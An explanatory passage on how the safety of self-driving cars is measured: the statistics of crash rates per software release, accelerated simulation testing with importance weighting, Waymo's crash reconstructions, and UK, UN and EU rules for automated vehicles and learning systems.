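Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. It evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. Pooled data can show whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but they are weaker evidence about the release now in use.

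How long a new release would need to build its own record depends on what is being tested. In the first half of 2026, the fleet drove at least 3.5 million miles a week. The benchmark predicts about 13 injury crashes in that many miles, so seven or fewer in a release's first week would be enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was better than the average human. At Waymo's usual rate, there would be two or three.

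Finding out whether the release is worse than the previous one is much harder. If its injury-crash rate were 20 percent higher, the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles, which would take well over a year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Showing that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles would take a year and a half even if nobody died.

A driver that kept learning on the road would have an even shorter record for each version. If its policy changed every day, each version would cover about half a million miles across the whole fleet. At the benchmark rate, about two injury crashes would be expected over that distance. Under the zero-event rule, the expected number must be at least three, so even a day without one would not prove that version better than an average human. Engineers would have to show that each change was safe before it took effect,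 for instance with confidence bounds from recorded data, or keep some protective part of the system fixed.

The mailing-list contributor also objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as a complete unknown, although nobody would put a car on the road without strong reasons to think it safe. A more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a car kills half as often as humans, and think that otherwise it kills exactly as often. Their odds are 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. About 137 million miles without a death would raise the odds to that level, half of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But this only helps if the initial 90 percent is justified, and engineers would need a new justification after a major update.

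### Testing dangerous encounters on purpose

Nearly all driving is uneventful, so most test miles provide little evidence about safety. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous encounters more frequent in simulation, then corrects the results for the increased frequency.

Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles, and the learned car crashes in one of every 100 such encounters, or once every 10 million miles. If the simulator produces a dangerous cut-in every 100 miles, the car will crash about once every 10,000 miles. Counting each crash as a thousandth of a crash then gives the correct rate with a thousandth of the driving. Engineers use the same importance weighting on recorded runs, but here it corrects for changed traffic instead of a changed policy.

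A real encounter depends on many small decisions by several road users, and making all of them more aggressive at once would produce weights too variable to use. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to drive aggressively only at critical moments. They removed the uneventful steps from the training data so that the cars learned only from the critical ones. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would cut 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. The team also tested a real car on test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic.

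The correction is only as accurate as the simulator's model of real traffic. If people cut in at twice the rate assumed in the simulator, the true rate of these crashes is twice the estimate. A hazard that the simulator never produces adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator and uses it to estimate a crash rate for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 test runs, the system crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as the average human. The researchers gave the system perfect information about its surroundings, so the runs tested its planning but not its sensors. The paper also compares simulated crashes with reported crashes on real roads. A gap this large is probably real, but a simulator accurate enough to show it might not be accurate enough to show that a driver is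 10 percent better than a human.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the people involved with its automated driver. The automated driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because the test only replays crashes that humans had, it cannot reveal crashes that a learned driver would cause and a human would not.

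### What the law asks for

British law sets a higher standard than average human driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall. The government began collecting evidence for these principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. None of the crash comparisons above directly tests whether a vehicle meets this standard, because their benchmarks include careless and drunk drivers.

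UN Regulation 157 sets a similar standard for automated lane keeping, requiring the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. Its guidance makes this calculable with a simple model of that driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger and then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². Engineers can run the model and the automated system through the same simulated cut-in and compare whether each one crashes. Every test then uses the same baseline, but the comparison covers only the situations that someone has chosen to simulate.

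In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it on for a vote planned for June. The draft combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer, a structured safety argument and monitoring of vehicles in use. Separately, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities have approved, and to seek approval again if it does. A driving policy that changed itself every night would be hard to fit into that process.

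The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning applies only to models that are frozen when the agency approves them. It covers learning from labelled and unlabelled data, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The agency's first proposal for detailed rules, in November 2025, covers only the same two kinds of learning. Neither document offers a way to approve an aircraft controller that keeps learning in flight, like the one on Ren and colleagues' quadcopter.
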